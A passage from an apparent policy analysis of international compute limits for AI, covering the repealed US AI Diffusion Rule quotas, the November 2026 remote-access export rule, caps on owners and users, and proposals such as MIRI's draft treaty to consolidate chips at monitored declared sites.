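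The quota was also tiny compared with what a few countries were building or planning. CSIS cites projections that Malaysia's data centres would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, with nearly half of that capacity designed for the newest AI chips. At the usual 150 megawatts per 100,000 H100s, the basic quota would have filled about 75 megawatts, or less than 5% of the capacity designed for those chips. India had plans for around 3,000 megawatts, and a single proposed campus in Brazil would have reached 4,750. Most middle-group countries had no comparable projects under way, and the limit would probably never have affected them.

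Malaysia could still have filled its data centres by leasing space to approved companies, most of which would have been American, and CSIS expected it to do so. The owner of a half-empty data centre has loan payments to make and will take the tenant who can move in first. Malaysia would then have had the buildings and the electricity demand, while American cloud companies held the chips. Critics saw this as a way of locking the middle group of countries into American suppliers, and CSIS names the United States as the main beneficiary "by design". An arms agreement with similar exemptions for approved owners could also change who owns the compute in a country without doing much to limit the amount.

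The quota in TPP would have stayed the same as chips improved, so a country could have bought fewer chips but the same amount of computing. CSIS argues that the quota would have shrunk over time, since 50,000 H100s are equivalent to about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 13,200 of its GB300s. This is slightly misleading, because the country's capacity would have shrunk only relative to the first group, which could buy without limit. BIS intended this, and according to CSIS the aim was to keep the middle group at least one generation behind the frontier. A global agreement that froze every country's capacity would not have the same effect, although it would bring back the complaint about freezing the ranking.

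Perhaps the most common objection was that countries short of American chips would turn to China. This looks weak for the years the quotas covered. CSIS, which takes the objection seriously, cites a projection that Huawei would have produced 1.8 million of its main AI chips by the end of 2025, while US companies would have installed 14.3 million generally faster chips in the United States alone. China would have wanted most of Huawei's output for itself. The objection is stronger over ten years. Countries that knew the US could cut them off would have had reason to invest in other suppliers, and CSIS thought some might together build a modest chip industry that depended on neither the US nor China. They might also have relied more on freely published models, many of them Chinese.

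CSIS points out that telling a country it may not try to lead in AI is politically very different from telling it that it was never likely to. The middle group of countries had no vote on their quotas, and the United States, which set them, accepted no limit on itself. Some of the anger was therefore about how the rule was made. A negotiated agreement might provoke less anger, though negotiators would still have to justify to Poland why Germany had a higher quota.

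### Non-enforcement, replacement drafts and repeal

On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the duties were due to begin, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Industry and several US partners had protested against the rule, and the administration preferred to negotiate with one government at a time. Steptoe expected large chip deals that same week with G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia, which it said the rule would have barred. Early predictions about the rule's future were mostly wrong. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) reported in February that the rule appeared to have bipartisan support. CSIS thought it more likely than not that the Trump administration would adopt and expand it.

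BIS's announcement that it would not enforce the quotas did not repeal them, and they stayed in the federal code for another 18 months. The Diffusion Rule had also moved an older licence requirement, for Chinese companies buying chips outside China, to a new part of the code. Exporters wondered whether that requirement still applied if BIS was ignoring the new part. Holland & Knight (2026) describe guidance in which BIS confirmed that it did. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, took up the non-enforcement policy in May 2026. It concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the policy was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The decision did not bring the quotas back into use.

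The promised replacement took even longer. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026, according to *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026), a post on Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows federal regulations. BIS withdrew the draft two weeks later, the blog reported in *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). According to the official summary, the rule would have rescinded parts of the Diffusion Rule and provided a more streamlined framework for exporting AI technology. It is unclear from the summary whether the draft kept country quotas in any form. By August the administration was planning a narrower successor, which it might show to companies as early as September, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*.

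BIS formally repealed the 2025 rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule aimed mainly at Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. The repeal removed the quotas and most of the other provisions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), two provisions remain: an exemption for companies that make or store chips bound for permitted customers, and the worldwide reach over chips that foreign factories make with US technology. The second matters more for country quotas, because a future administration that wanted to revive them would still have much of the legal reach it needed.

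### Evidence from a rule that nobody enforced

When BIS repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, it wrote that the rule "has never been enforced," so there are no results from the quotas to study. The agency had set up a public dashboard to show how much of its quota each country had used, but the page lists its last update as 15 January 2025, the day the rule appeared in the Federal Register.

So it remains unknown whether companies would have respected the limits, whether smuggling would have fallen, or whether chips meant for Malaysia would have gone to Australia, as CSIS predicted. Chip sales between January and May 2025 are weak evidence because the expected quotas could have both lowered and raised them. Some companies may have postponed projects in the middle group of countries, while others had good reason to buy early. Steptoe notes that Chinese firms stockpile when they expect new controls.

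The quotas were dropped because of a change of government and objections from people who expected to lose by them, not because they had failed in practice. This is some evidence that such quotas may not last, since one administration could drop in four months what another had announced as a three-year plan. A treaty would be harder to abandon, although the fate of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe suggests that it might not last either.

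The rule is more informative as a piece of drafting, because it shows that a government can write country quotas in TPP, convert them into numbers of chips and attach them to an existing licensing system. BIS had far more control over the supply of chips than any treaty body is likely to have, but it still chose not to limit the total in any country. A strict ceiling on Malaysia would have restricted Microsoft and Oracle as well as their local competitors. The parties to a compute treaty would come under the same pressure from their own companies, and if they gave in, the figure in the treaty's annex could be as far from the real total as Malaysia's quota would have been.

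## The case for limiting owners and users instead

The US government dropped its country quotas in 2025 but kept restricting chips by the nationality of companies. In November 2026 it extended those restrictions to companies that rent chips, as well as those that buy them. The rationale is that a limit should apply to whoever directs the chips. A company that rents a campus in Malaysia for three months decides what the chips compute and takes the finished model home. The Malaysian government is left with the same buildings as before, so a ceiling on Malaysia would restrict the host country instead of the company that directed the chips.

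Limits on owners and users also have practical advantages. Negotiators would not have to set a figure for every country or justify to Poland why Germany may host more. A country with cheap electricity could host as many chips as its customers were allowed to use. A company could not gain capacity by moving chips abroad, because 100,000 chips would count the same toward its limit in Texas as in Malaysia.

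The CFE Treaty is a loose precedent because it exempted aircraft from its regional limits and capped only the number each side had. The use of chips can shift between places even more easily than aircraft can, so the same reasoning supports limiting how much compute each owner or user has, rather than how much is in each place.

This parallel is an inference from the treaty, and an imperfect one. An air force uses the bombers it owns, so a limit on the owner also limited the user, but other people often use a company's chips. The drafters also gave up on zones for aircraft partly because such limits would have been very hard to verify, whereas a data centre stays in place and inspectors can count its chips. The parallel therefore supports limits on users better than limits on owners, although inspectors can't tell who the users are just by visiting the site.

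### States, companies and renters

A cap on owners could apply to states or to companies. The national ceilings of the adapted CFE Treaty covered what each state owned, which made sense because armies owned the tanks. Private companies own most AI chips, so a cap on government property would miss nearly all of them. A cap on states would have to count the chips of all the companies based in each one, and each government would then have to divide its allowance among those companies.

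In a hypothetical country A, the government owns 200,000 H100-equivalents. Ten companies based in A own 1 million each, all of them in A, and together rent another 3 million in other countries. Foreign companies own another 1 million in A, which they use themselves.

| What the limit covers | Count for A | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chips the government owns | 0.2 million | All private capacity |
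| Chips the government and A's companies own | 10.2 million | The 3 million rented abroad and the 1 million foreign-owned chips in A |
| Chips any one company owns | 1 million for each of ten companies | The number of companies, and whatever they rent |
| Chips the government and A's companies use | 13.2 million | The 1 million foreign-owned chips in A |

A treaty that capped each company at 1 million would not cap a country's total, which also depends on how many companies the country has. Country A's ten companies would all comply with a combined 10 million, and two companies of the same size in country D would comply with a combined 2 million. An eleventh company in A could add another million without breaking any rule.

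The company cap would still stop a single developer from gathering 5 million chips, which a cap on A's total would allow. People who mainly fear one company getting far ahead should prefer caps on companies, while those who fear a race between countries should prefer caps on states.

A user limit covers rented capacity, which both kinds of owner cap miss, but it doesn't count idle chips. If A's companies left 4 million of their chips idle, the count of chips in use would fall to 9.2 million, even though the idle chips would still be in A and could be used the next day.

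### The American rule of November 2026

A US export rule is the closest thing to a user limit in force today. Until it took effect, a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced American chips could lawfully rent them. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the US law firm Wiley, BIS concluded in 2009 that its rules did not cover computing capacity provided over a network, and reaffirmed this in 2014. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that a licence requirement for chip sales, dating from 2023, covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they are. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could therefore rent chips that nobody could sell it without a licence.

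BIS narrowed this gap with a rule on 19 November 2026. According to its press release (BIS, 2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule still doesn't treat renting as an export. It puts the duty on whoever supplies or transfers the chips, presumably because BIS has authority over American technology but very little over a renter in Shanghai.

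A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced AI chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Compute is significant above 12,000,000 TPP. At about 15,800 TPP for an H100, that comes to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

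About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, enough to fill about 95 servers, would reach the BIS threshold, as would about 330 of its newer B200s. Under the small-order allowance of the 2025 rule, one buyer could have ordered more than twice that many H100s each year without a licence. At 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s would need 38 days for a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the lowest limit in the published treaty drafts, and more than ten years for one of 10²⁶. The threshold is therefore far below what a developer needs to train a leading model.

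The supplier's knowledge matters only at the time of the transaction, but Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also applies to later changes of use, even if whoever then holds the chips took no part in the original sale. Suppose Nvidia sells chips to a Malaysian cloud company in January, and the cloud company signs its first Chinese customer in June. In January there was no Chinese customer for Nvidia to know about, but the cloud company would need its own licence before it gave Chinese customers more than the threshold. It would still need the licence if it built the American chips into foreign-made servers, because the rule has no exemption for products with a small American share.

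### Linked data centres and existing contracts

To stop operators from staying below the threshold by splitting a customer's chips across several buildings, the rule counts the chips in *linked data centres* together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites whose network lets them pool hardware, share work and keep copies of the same data, so that they run as one. An operator that rents 300 H100s to Chinese customers at each of three sites needs a licence if the sites are linked, because the total is 900, but not if they are counted separately.

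The requirement adds up computing capacity by network rather than by customer, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers, 7,000 in all, without triggering it. A true user limit would count all 7,000 together.

The threshold's effect also depends on whether it applies to each customer or to all of them together. Morrison Foerster refer to compute provided to "companies" with a headquarters in the listed countries, while Wiley refer to compute provided to "an entity". A data centre with ten Chinese customers using 500 H100s each would be far over the threshold if BIS adds them up, but under it if BIS counts each customer separately. Morrison Foerster advise companies to comment on the threshold and the method of aggregation before the public comment period closes on 19 January 2027.

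Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years. An operator with a contract until 2031 may therefore have to break it if BIS refuses the licence. If the operator continues the service without a licence, it may "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a company that needs new chips every year but weaker for one that has finished building. Morrison Foerster also call some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable, so an operator might challenge them in court.

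Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that the rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies run. The rule therefore partly limits what the chips are used for. It exempts a large and fairly harmless business, but the same chips can also train a language model, so enforcing the rule requires knowing which they are doing. According to Tan, cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, although they are technically able to.

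### Nationality and geography in one rule

Under a separate part of the rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whoever the final customers are. BIS says these countries carry a higher than normal risk of diversion, meaning that chips might be passed on to buyers who are not allowed to have them. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the rule contains no country-by-country evidence of that risk.

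This requirement doesn't apply to companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent if the supplier reports the transactions. Stan says this means monthly reports. The exclusion doesn't appear to cover the separate requirement for data centres with Chinese customers.

| Who runs the data centre, and where | Customer | Licence? |
|---|---|---|
| US company in Malaysia | Malaysian bank | No, but reports are due |
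| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Malaysian bank | Yes, because of the place |
| Japanese company in Japan | Japanese bank | No |
| Japanese company in Japan | Chinese company, 1,000 H100s | Yes, because of the customer |
| US company in Malaysia | Chinese company, 1,000 H100s | Yes, because of the customer |
| US company in Virginia | Chinese company, 1,000 H100s | Probably not, because nobody exports the chips |

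The mixture has some logic. Smugglers have to move chips physically, so it makes sense to watch the places the chips might leave from, but a renter can be anywhere, so only its identity matters. The exclusion for American companies is harder to explain by location, since ownership doesn't change where a server in Kuala Lumpur is. BIS presumably trusts American owners more, or finds them easier to punish.

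The last row of the table weakens the case for describing the rule as a limit on users. Six months before the rule appeared, Tan explained that BIS has few tools to restrict remote access to data centres inside the United States, because a sale to a company operating there isn't an export. The new rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it seems to leave that gap open. Tan thinks Chinese companies have so far preferred to rent outside the United States because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home, but he expects them to consider American data centres if only foreign ones are restricted.

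Neither part of the rule caps total computing capacity. BIS can license as much Chinese use as it likes, and nothing in the rule requires anyone to add up the capacity a Chinese company rents around the world. A treaty could borrow the rule's definitions of a user, a threshold and a linked site, but its drafters would have to add a cap.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been working on a broader law, the Remote Access Security Act, which would redefine exports to include remote access to compute. BIS could then regulate the rental itself, including at data centres inside the United States, but would not have to. If it did, cloud providers would have to check that their buyers and end users were unrestricted or had a licence, and those that failed to comply could face civil and criminal penalties.

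An earlier version passed the House of Representatives in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The House passed the revised bill by 369 votes to 22, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a post by the data centre contractor Introl. In mid-November 2026, ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) still described the bill as passed by the House and mentioned no Senate vote. Two House members introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, in June, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department.

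The main argument for controlling cloud access is that it makes little sense for the United States to refuse to sell a chip to a Chinese company but let the company use the same chip over a network. Tan also argues that a licence to buy chips is worth more to Beijing in bargaining if Chinese companies can't rent something better. That argument became more relevant in January 2026, when BIS began to review exports of the H200 to China case by case instead of normally refusing them. Supporters also say that rented chips help Chinese developers catch up with the American companies that paid for the research.

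Tan gives roughly equal space to the opposing arguments, and several are strong. Washington can use this leverage only once, and using it early might push China to make its own chips faster. China can also retaliate. When the United States extended export controls in 2025 to subsidiaries majority-owned by restricted Chinese companies, China imposed sweeping restrictions on rare earths, and it still controls 93% of the world's magnet manufacturing. Data centre owners in Southeast Asia may turn to Chinese chips to avoid the paperwork, although China currently has few to spare. US law lets intelligence agencies collect information on foreigners from American cloud providers, so restricting Chinese developers' access may also make it harder to see what they are doing.

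Some critics doubt that the problem is large enough to justify such limits. Tan cites a Shanghai start-up that rents about 2,300 Blackwell chips, enough to adjust an existing frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. But the same article mentions a Tencent contract for 15,000 B200s, equivalent to about 34,000 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, those chips would finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about three months.

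These arguments are about one country restricting another, and not all of them apply to an agreement. China would have no reason to retaliate against a limit it had agreed to, and the United States would not be using up leverage. Checking customers would still be a burden. Tan cites assessments by GAO, the congressional audit agency, that hardware controls alone already strain BIS's resources, and a treaty that limited users everywhere would require similar checks on American customers too.

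### Shell companies, joint ventures and break-ups

Tan writes that renters can hide by using shell companies with anonymous owners, using private networks that disguise their location, or splitting training across several clusters so that no provider sees the total. A treaty would need a way to trace owners, and a limit that relied on what customers said about themselves would mainly restrict those who told the truth.

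The best reply is to check large renters more closely, because a shell company has to pay for the chips it rents and few unknown companies can pay for 100,000. Tan suggests applying strict identity checks first to known restricted companies and their affiliates, auditing any renter above a certain amount of compute, and reviewing licence applications more closely for clusters large enough to train frontier models. The reply is much weaker at 760 chips, because many ordinary start-ups rent that many. A treaty aimed at the largest training runs could set its threshold far higher than BIS did and have fewer customers to check, but it would then depend more on adding up smaller rentals correctly.

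Joint ventures are difficult even when everyone is honest. Suppose a company from A and a company from C each own half of a venture with 1 million H100-equivalents. The venture may have no ultimate parent, so a rule that applies to ultimate parents could miss it. Counting half the chips toward each partner's limit seems fair, but either partner might use the whole million for a month. Counting the whole million toward both limits would prevent that, but it would count every chip twice.

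US export law has tried an ownership threshold. A rule issued by BIS (2025) extended controls on companies on its restricted list, the Entity List, to any entity at least 50% owned by one or more of them. A venture would be covered if two listed companies each held 25%, but not if its only listed owner held 49%, so owners could avoid the controls by keeping listed companies' combined stake below 50%. BIS suspended the rule after about six weeks, and its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless extended. China had responded to the rule with restrictions on rare earths, so an ownership test that looks technical can evidently become a major diplomatic issue.

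A developer that owns 3 million under a cap of 1 million could also split into three companies that each comply. Counting by ultimate parent would combine subsidiaries but not separate companies, even if the same people hold shares in all three. Drafters could count companies together when they share staff or train models jointly, much as BIS counts linked data centres. If the three become real rivals, supporters of a company cap might consider the split a success, because no single developer would own 3 million any more. But the country's total would stay the same, so the split wouldn't address worries about a national race.

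### The state behind the company

The strongest objection to company caps is that a government can take over what its companies own. In the example above, A's government could order its ten companies to use their 10 million chips for one project, even though each company had stayed within its limit until then. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to fill government orders before those of other customers. The Chinese government could probably redirect its companies' chips even more easily.

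A state cap that counts all the companies based in a country partly addresses the risk of seizure, because it limits in advance how many chips those companies hold. It doesn't cover foreign-owned chips on the same territory, which the government could also seize, so the argument for territorial ceilings still holds for those. User limits offer no protection against a government that has decided to break the treaty, because they restrict only how chips are used and it can ignore them. A treaty meant to slow a sudden breakout therefore has to limit chip stocks in some way, while one meant to govern ordinary commercial training can rely heavily on user limits.

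Company caps may also make a takeover harder in practice. Ten rival companies have different software, staff and networks, which would take time to combine. Taking over a single company with 10 million chips would avoid that delay. Nobody knows how long the delay would be, and a government that expected to break the agreement could prepare for it.

### Reaching into other countries

Limits on owners and users require governments to regulate activity in other countries. The US rule in effect restricts which Chinese customers a Malaysian company may serve in Malaysia. Stan reports that Commerce would also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, with import restrictions among the possible penalties. Tan expects such controls to cost host countries revenue and cause friction, particularly in Southeast Asia. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after BIS released the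 text, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

Much of this resentment comes from one government imposing the rule on the others. Under a treaty, Malaysia could adopt the user limits as its own law and refuse customers who were over them, and China could order its companies not to rent more than their share. Countries that stayed out would be free to serve anyone, but they would still need chips. The United States and China have authority over almost all of the supply, so if both joined, they could make the same user limits a condition of every sale. Countries outside the treaty would then be in roughly the position Malaysia is in now, except that two great powers would set the terms instead of one.

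## The case for gathering compute at a few declared sites

Limits on the compute of countries, owners or users all depend on someone counting chips and checking what they do. To make this easier, some treaty designers propose moving AI chips into a small number of *declared sites*, which governments would report to an international body and open to its monitoring. The rule would restrict which buildings may house chips, but not how much compute a country may have.

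The most detailed plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose own technical body would coordinate the monitoring.

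### Fewer addresses to inspect

Most of the world's AI chips are probably in large data centres already, so consolidation could eliminate many sites by moving relatively few chips. Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, with 99% of them at 198 campuses of 100,000 each and the other 200,000 in clusters of 100 at 2,000 separate sites. Moving those clusters into two more campuses would cut the number of sites from 2,198 to 200. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities.

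Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue for consolidating compute both within and between countries. Consolidating within a country would leave fewer buildings that need strict security and monitoring, and consolidating between countries would reduce the number of governments that have to join an agreement for it to work. They think the location of the chips matters most, since people elsewhere can still own them or use them over a network.

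A rule about where chips may be kept also leaves inspectors with less to prove. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) outlines a hypothetical agreement that would allow data-centre chips only in factories, data centres, storage and destruction facilities, or briefly in transit between them. A hundred such chips in an office basement would be a violation even if they had never been switched on. Inspectors would still have to look for undeclared clusters, including any inside declared sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking the buildings for hidden rooms during construction.

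Other plans would accept less complete coverage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends inspecting only the largest clusters, perhaps by checking randomly chosen chips for tampering, to protect trade secrets. Plan A would track 98.5% of chips through audited "whitesites", according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026).

### What Article V requires

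Article V of the MIRI draft covers every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each party would have to find and list every larger cluster in its jurisdiction and gather them at declared sites. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work on the same jobs or share connections faster than 25 gigabits a second. A university could therefore keep at most two eight-chip H100 servers in its own building.

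The parties would update their lists every 90 days, with serial numbers where available. Moving any AI chips would require two weeks' notice and the technical body's approval, and a broken chip would count as working until the body had arranged certification of its destruction. Inspectors would need physical access to every site. The draft's example of good access is a site that a team could reach within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. If a country still had too many sites to monitor, the technical body could require it to consolidate further.

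According to the draft's appendix on consolidation, sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could typically keep running where they are with added monitoring, while clusters below 1,000 would have to move. The owners of those smaller clusters would still own the chips and would use them remotely, much as cloud customers do.

The same appendix has a timetable for registering the clusters. The training times below are for a run of 10²⁴ operations, the largest the draft allows.

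| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to reach the training limit | Deadline for registering it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Below the top row, the deadlines follow the training times closely, so authorities would find a cluster at around the time it could finish a banned run. The last deadline, two years, conflicts with Article V, which allows only 120 days for everything above 16 H100-equivalents, but it seems more realistic for the smallest clusters. Scher and colleagues expect that finding clusters below 100 H100-equivalents may be quite difficult, and some countries would first have to build space for the chips they had to move.

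The top row also shows why quick access for inspectors would not be enough. A campus with 100,000 H100-equivalents could pass the limit before inspectors landed, so the draft requires continuous on-site verification, using methods such as cameras, power sensors and resident inspectors. A 12-hour journey would matter less for a much larger run of 10²⁶ operations, which would take the same campus about 12 days.

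Sixteen chips may look like an absurdly low threshold. On the draft's assumptions about speed, 16 H100s would need about 200 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. But the draft cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year. After five years of such progress, the same 16 chips could get an equally capable model in about ten months:

200 years ÷ 3⁵ ≈ 0.8 years

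The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because otherwise the parties would have to keep lowering the threshold and eventually monitor consumer computers. Scher and colleagues think such monitoring may be impossible and would be wrong even if it were possible.

### A location rule without national shares

The MIRI draft limits the size of training runs but sets no ceiling or share for any country's computing capacity. Under the draft, the United States could keep its lead over China and put all its chips in Texas. The coalition's executive council could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, but the draft has no formula for dividing them among countries. The draft's Article V requires chips to be concentrated because this makes them easier to monitor, whereas the CFE Treaty used zones to prevent concentrations of tanks.

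In the draft, gathering compute at a few declared sites is also meant to discourage breakout. Other states can watch and disable a few known sites more easily than thousands of scattered ones, and a government that expects them to do so has less reason to cheat. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the world's AI chips instead. A defector might then need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure, but they doubted the delay was worth losing useful AI services.

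A territorial ceiling would still add something to this scheme, because a party that expelled the inspectors would keep every chip on its soil, even if the other parties knew where the chips were. The draft's success would then depend on whether the other parties were willing to sabotage or bomb data centres in a country that might have nuclear weapons.

### Separation from other computers, military bases and cities

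Article V also requires parties to try to keep AI chips apart from unrelated computers. Scher and Thiergart explain that when the two share a building, its total power use reveals little about the AI chips. Suppose a data centre uses 10 megawatts for AI chips and 10 for a bank's servers. If the meter rises from 20 to 23 megawatts, an inspector can't tell whether the chips or the servers are using the extra power. In a building with no unrelated computers, it must be going to the AI chips or to equipment that supports them.

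A power meter is good at showing that chips are off, which the MIRI draft requires whenever the technical body can't verify their use, but it is less reliable for showing what running chips are doing. In one of Scher and Thiergart's examples, training uses 40% of the hardware's capacity on average and inference uses 20%. A government could make training look like inference by running it at half speed. The training would take twice as long, but the government might well accept the delay. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving inspectors temporary access to the code so that they can record the power pattern of permitted work and compare later readings with it.

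The commentary on Article V treats separating AI hardware from other computers as useful but not essential. Many data centres now contain both, and splitting them up could be more trouble than monitoring them together.

Scher and Thiergart also advise against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities. Inspectors there might learn secrets unrelated to AI, so the armed forces would have a good reason to keep them out. The MIRI draft is less strict and would let militaries and intelligence agencies keep their own clusters, with more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues admit that treating these clusters differently might seem unfair. It could also be a serious weakness, because a government planning to break the treaty would probably choose the sites with the lightest inspections.

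The draft does not require sites to be far from cities. Its commentary gives two reasons: other states could probably shut down a data centre without much harm to people nearby, and companies already build many data centres near cities. The appendix, however, says that some large sites may eventually have to move away from population centres. Distance would protect residents in a military strike, but a remote site might be harder for inspectors to reach.

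### A single point at which to cut supply

A campus with 100,000 H100s depends heavily on its substation, so the host government can stop it by ordering the utility to disconnect the site and the operator to turn off any generators. Stopping the same number of chips in clusters of 100 would take 1,000 separate disconnections. Keeping AI chips apart from other computers also helps, because cutting the power to an AI-only site does not take a hospital's records offline.

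A host can use this power against a company, but it has no reason to use it against its own secret project. The MIRI draft therefore mentions devices that would let the executive council disable chips remotely if it could not verify compliance. The council would at first include only the United States and China and would decide by consensus, so either country could apparently block an order to disable its own chips.

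The commentary describes a way round this veto. Each country could install switches that let the other permanently shut off its clusters. But then a false alarm, or a hacker who took control of the switches, could destroy much of a country's AI industry. Governments might accept that risk for a few sites that train frontier models, but probably not for the data centres their banks and hospitals rely on.

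### Objections to consolidation

Large sites are attractive targets for attack, and a host that seizes one gains a lot of compute at once. Supporters can answer that an open seizure at least warns everyone else. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, made this argument about nuclear plants. It advised the US State Department on putting the most dangerous plants under an international authority. Under its plan, seizing a plant would be a clear signal of "warlike intent", and other nations would still be able to respond.

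The warning would be less useful with AI. In 1946 the planners expected it to give other countries time to prepare for atomic war, but a host country that seized a campus with its software intact could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations there in 12 days.

Consolidation also favours countries that already host large sites. They would keep their campuses, while a country with 3,000 H100-equivalents in 40 small clusters would have to build a site or rent space abroad. The advantage would grow if governments also tried to reduce the number of countries with large amounts of compute. For example, the United States could normally refuse chip exports to countries that are not close allies, a measure that Scher and Thiergart list. They warn that this could reduce American influence and speed up China's chip production.

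*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* openly stated a similar advantage. American plants would stay in the United States throughout the transition to international control, so if the plan broke down, the country would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". This was meant to reassure Americans, but it also gave the Soviet Union a reason to distrust the plan. The Soviet Union opposed the version that the United States put to the United Nations later that year, and the authority was never created.

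Another objection is that gathering compute would give power to whoever runs the sites. Universities and small companies would become tenants of a few large operators, and Article V has no rule on what an operator may charge or when it may turn a tenant away. The draft does suggest compensation and subsidised electricity for owners who move their chips. Scher and Thiergart propose tax incentives, or public computing centres cheap enough that small institutions would not need chips of their own.

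The government would also gain power, since it could control who used AI by controlling a few buildings. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could misuse centralised infrastructure for authoritarian ends. They argue that narrow legal powers and multilateral controls could limit abuse, and that the present course is more dangerous because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This is a reasonable answer to people who want no treaty at all, but it does not show that consolidation is safer than a treaty that monitors chips where they already are.

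The commentary describes consolidation as the only feasible option at present, apart from destroying the chips, because existing chips are not secure enough for remote monitoring. It cites an estimate that secure mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, and reports no significant progress in the year or so afterward. A treaty could therefore require consolidation for a fixed period and review that requirement once inspectors could reliably monitor chips remotely.

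Ordinary users would lose some local capacity in the meantime, but for most of them the loss would be small because they already rent chips over a network and could continue to do so. The rule would be harder on organisations that bought their own hardware to avoid depending on a network or a cloud provider. For example, a hospital that wanted to keep patient data on its premises could have at most 16 H100s there.

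### Shared international sites

If each country consolidates its own chips, no government has to hand any over, which should make the rule easier to accept. But every government would still have access to its chips if the treaty collapsed. Shared sites would take some chips out of national control.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single international facility, the only place in the world allowed to train the most advanced models. Member states would require cloud providers to block training runs above a set size everywhere else. The paper suggests a threshold of 10²⁴ operations, the same as in the MIRI draft. The facility would have no internet connection and would be in a neutral country. The paper gives Singapore as an example because of its technical expertise, stability and good relations with both the United States and China.

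Data centres outside the MAGIC facility could still run finished models and train smaller ones, so governments would have to check that nobody was using them for a banned run. *Taking control* (2023) pairs the facility with a global compute cap, so that the facility's researchers would not have to race against outside developers.

A single site makes the choice of host extremely important. If Singapore were the host, it could stop the world's only advanced AI project by cutting off its electricity, and a stronger neighbour could threaten Singapore. The site might also need more power than Singapore could supply, since a million H100s would need about 1,500 megawatts, a heavy load for a city state. Hausenloy and colleagues consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs instead of a single site, but expect it to be harder to secure and control. They leave open whether governments would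 agree to the moratorium the plan depends on.

Some proposals involve more modest kinds of sharing. Scher and Thiergart describe a data centre, possibly in a neutral country, where inspectors would rerun parts of the work that governments had declared and compare the results. It would not have to hold a country's whole stock of chips, but both sides would have to trust its hardware, and any company in the supply chain could have built in a back door. The MIRI commentary mentions moving key infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner left the treaty. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) proposes that European countries and other "bridge powers" pool their compute, though to build frontier models rather than to verify a limit.

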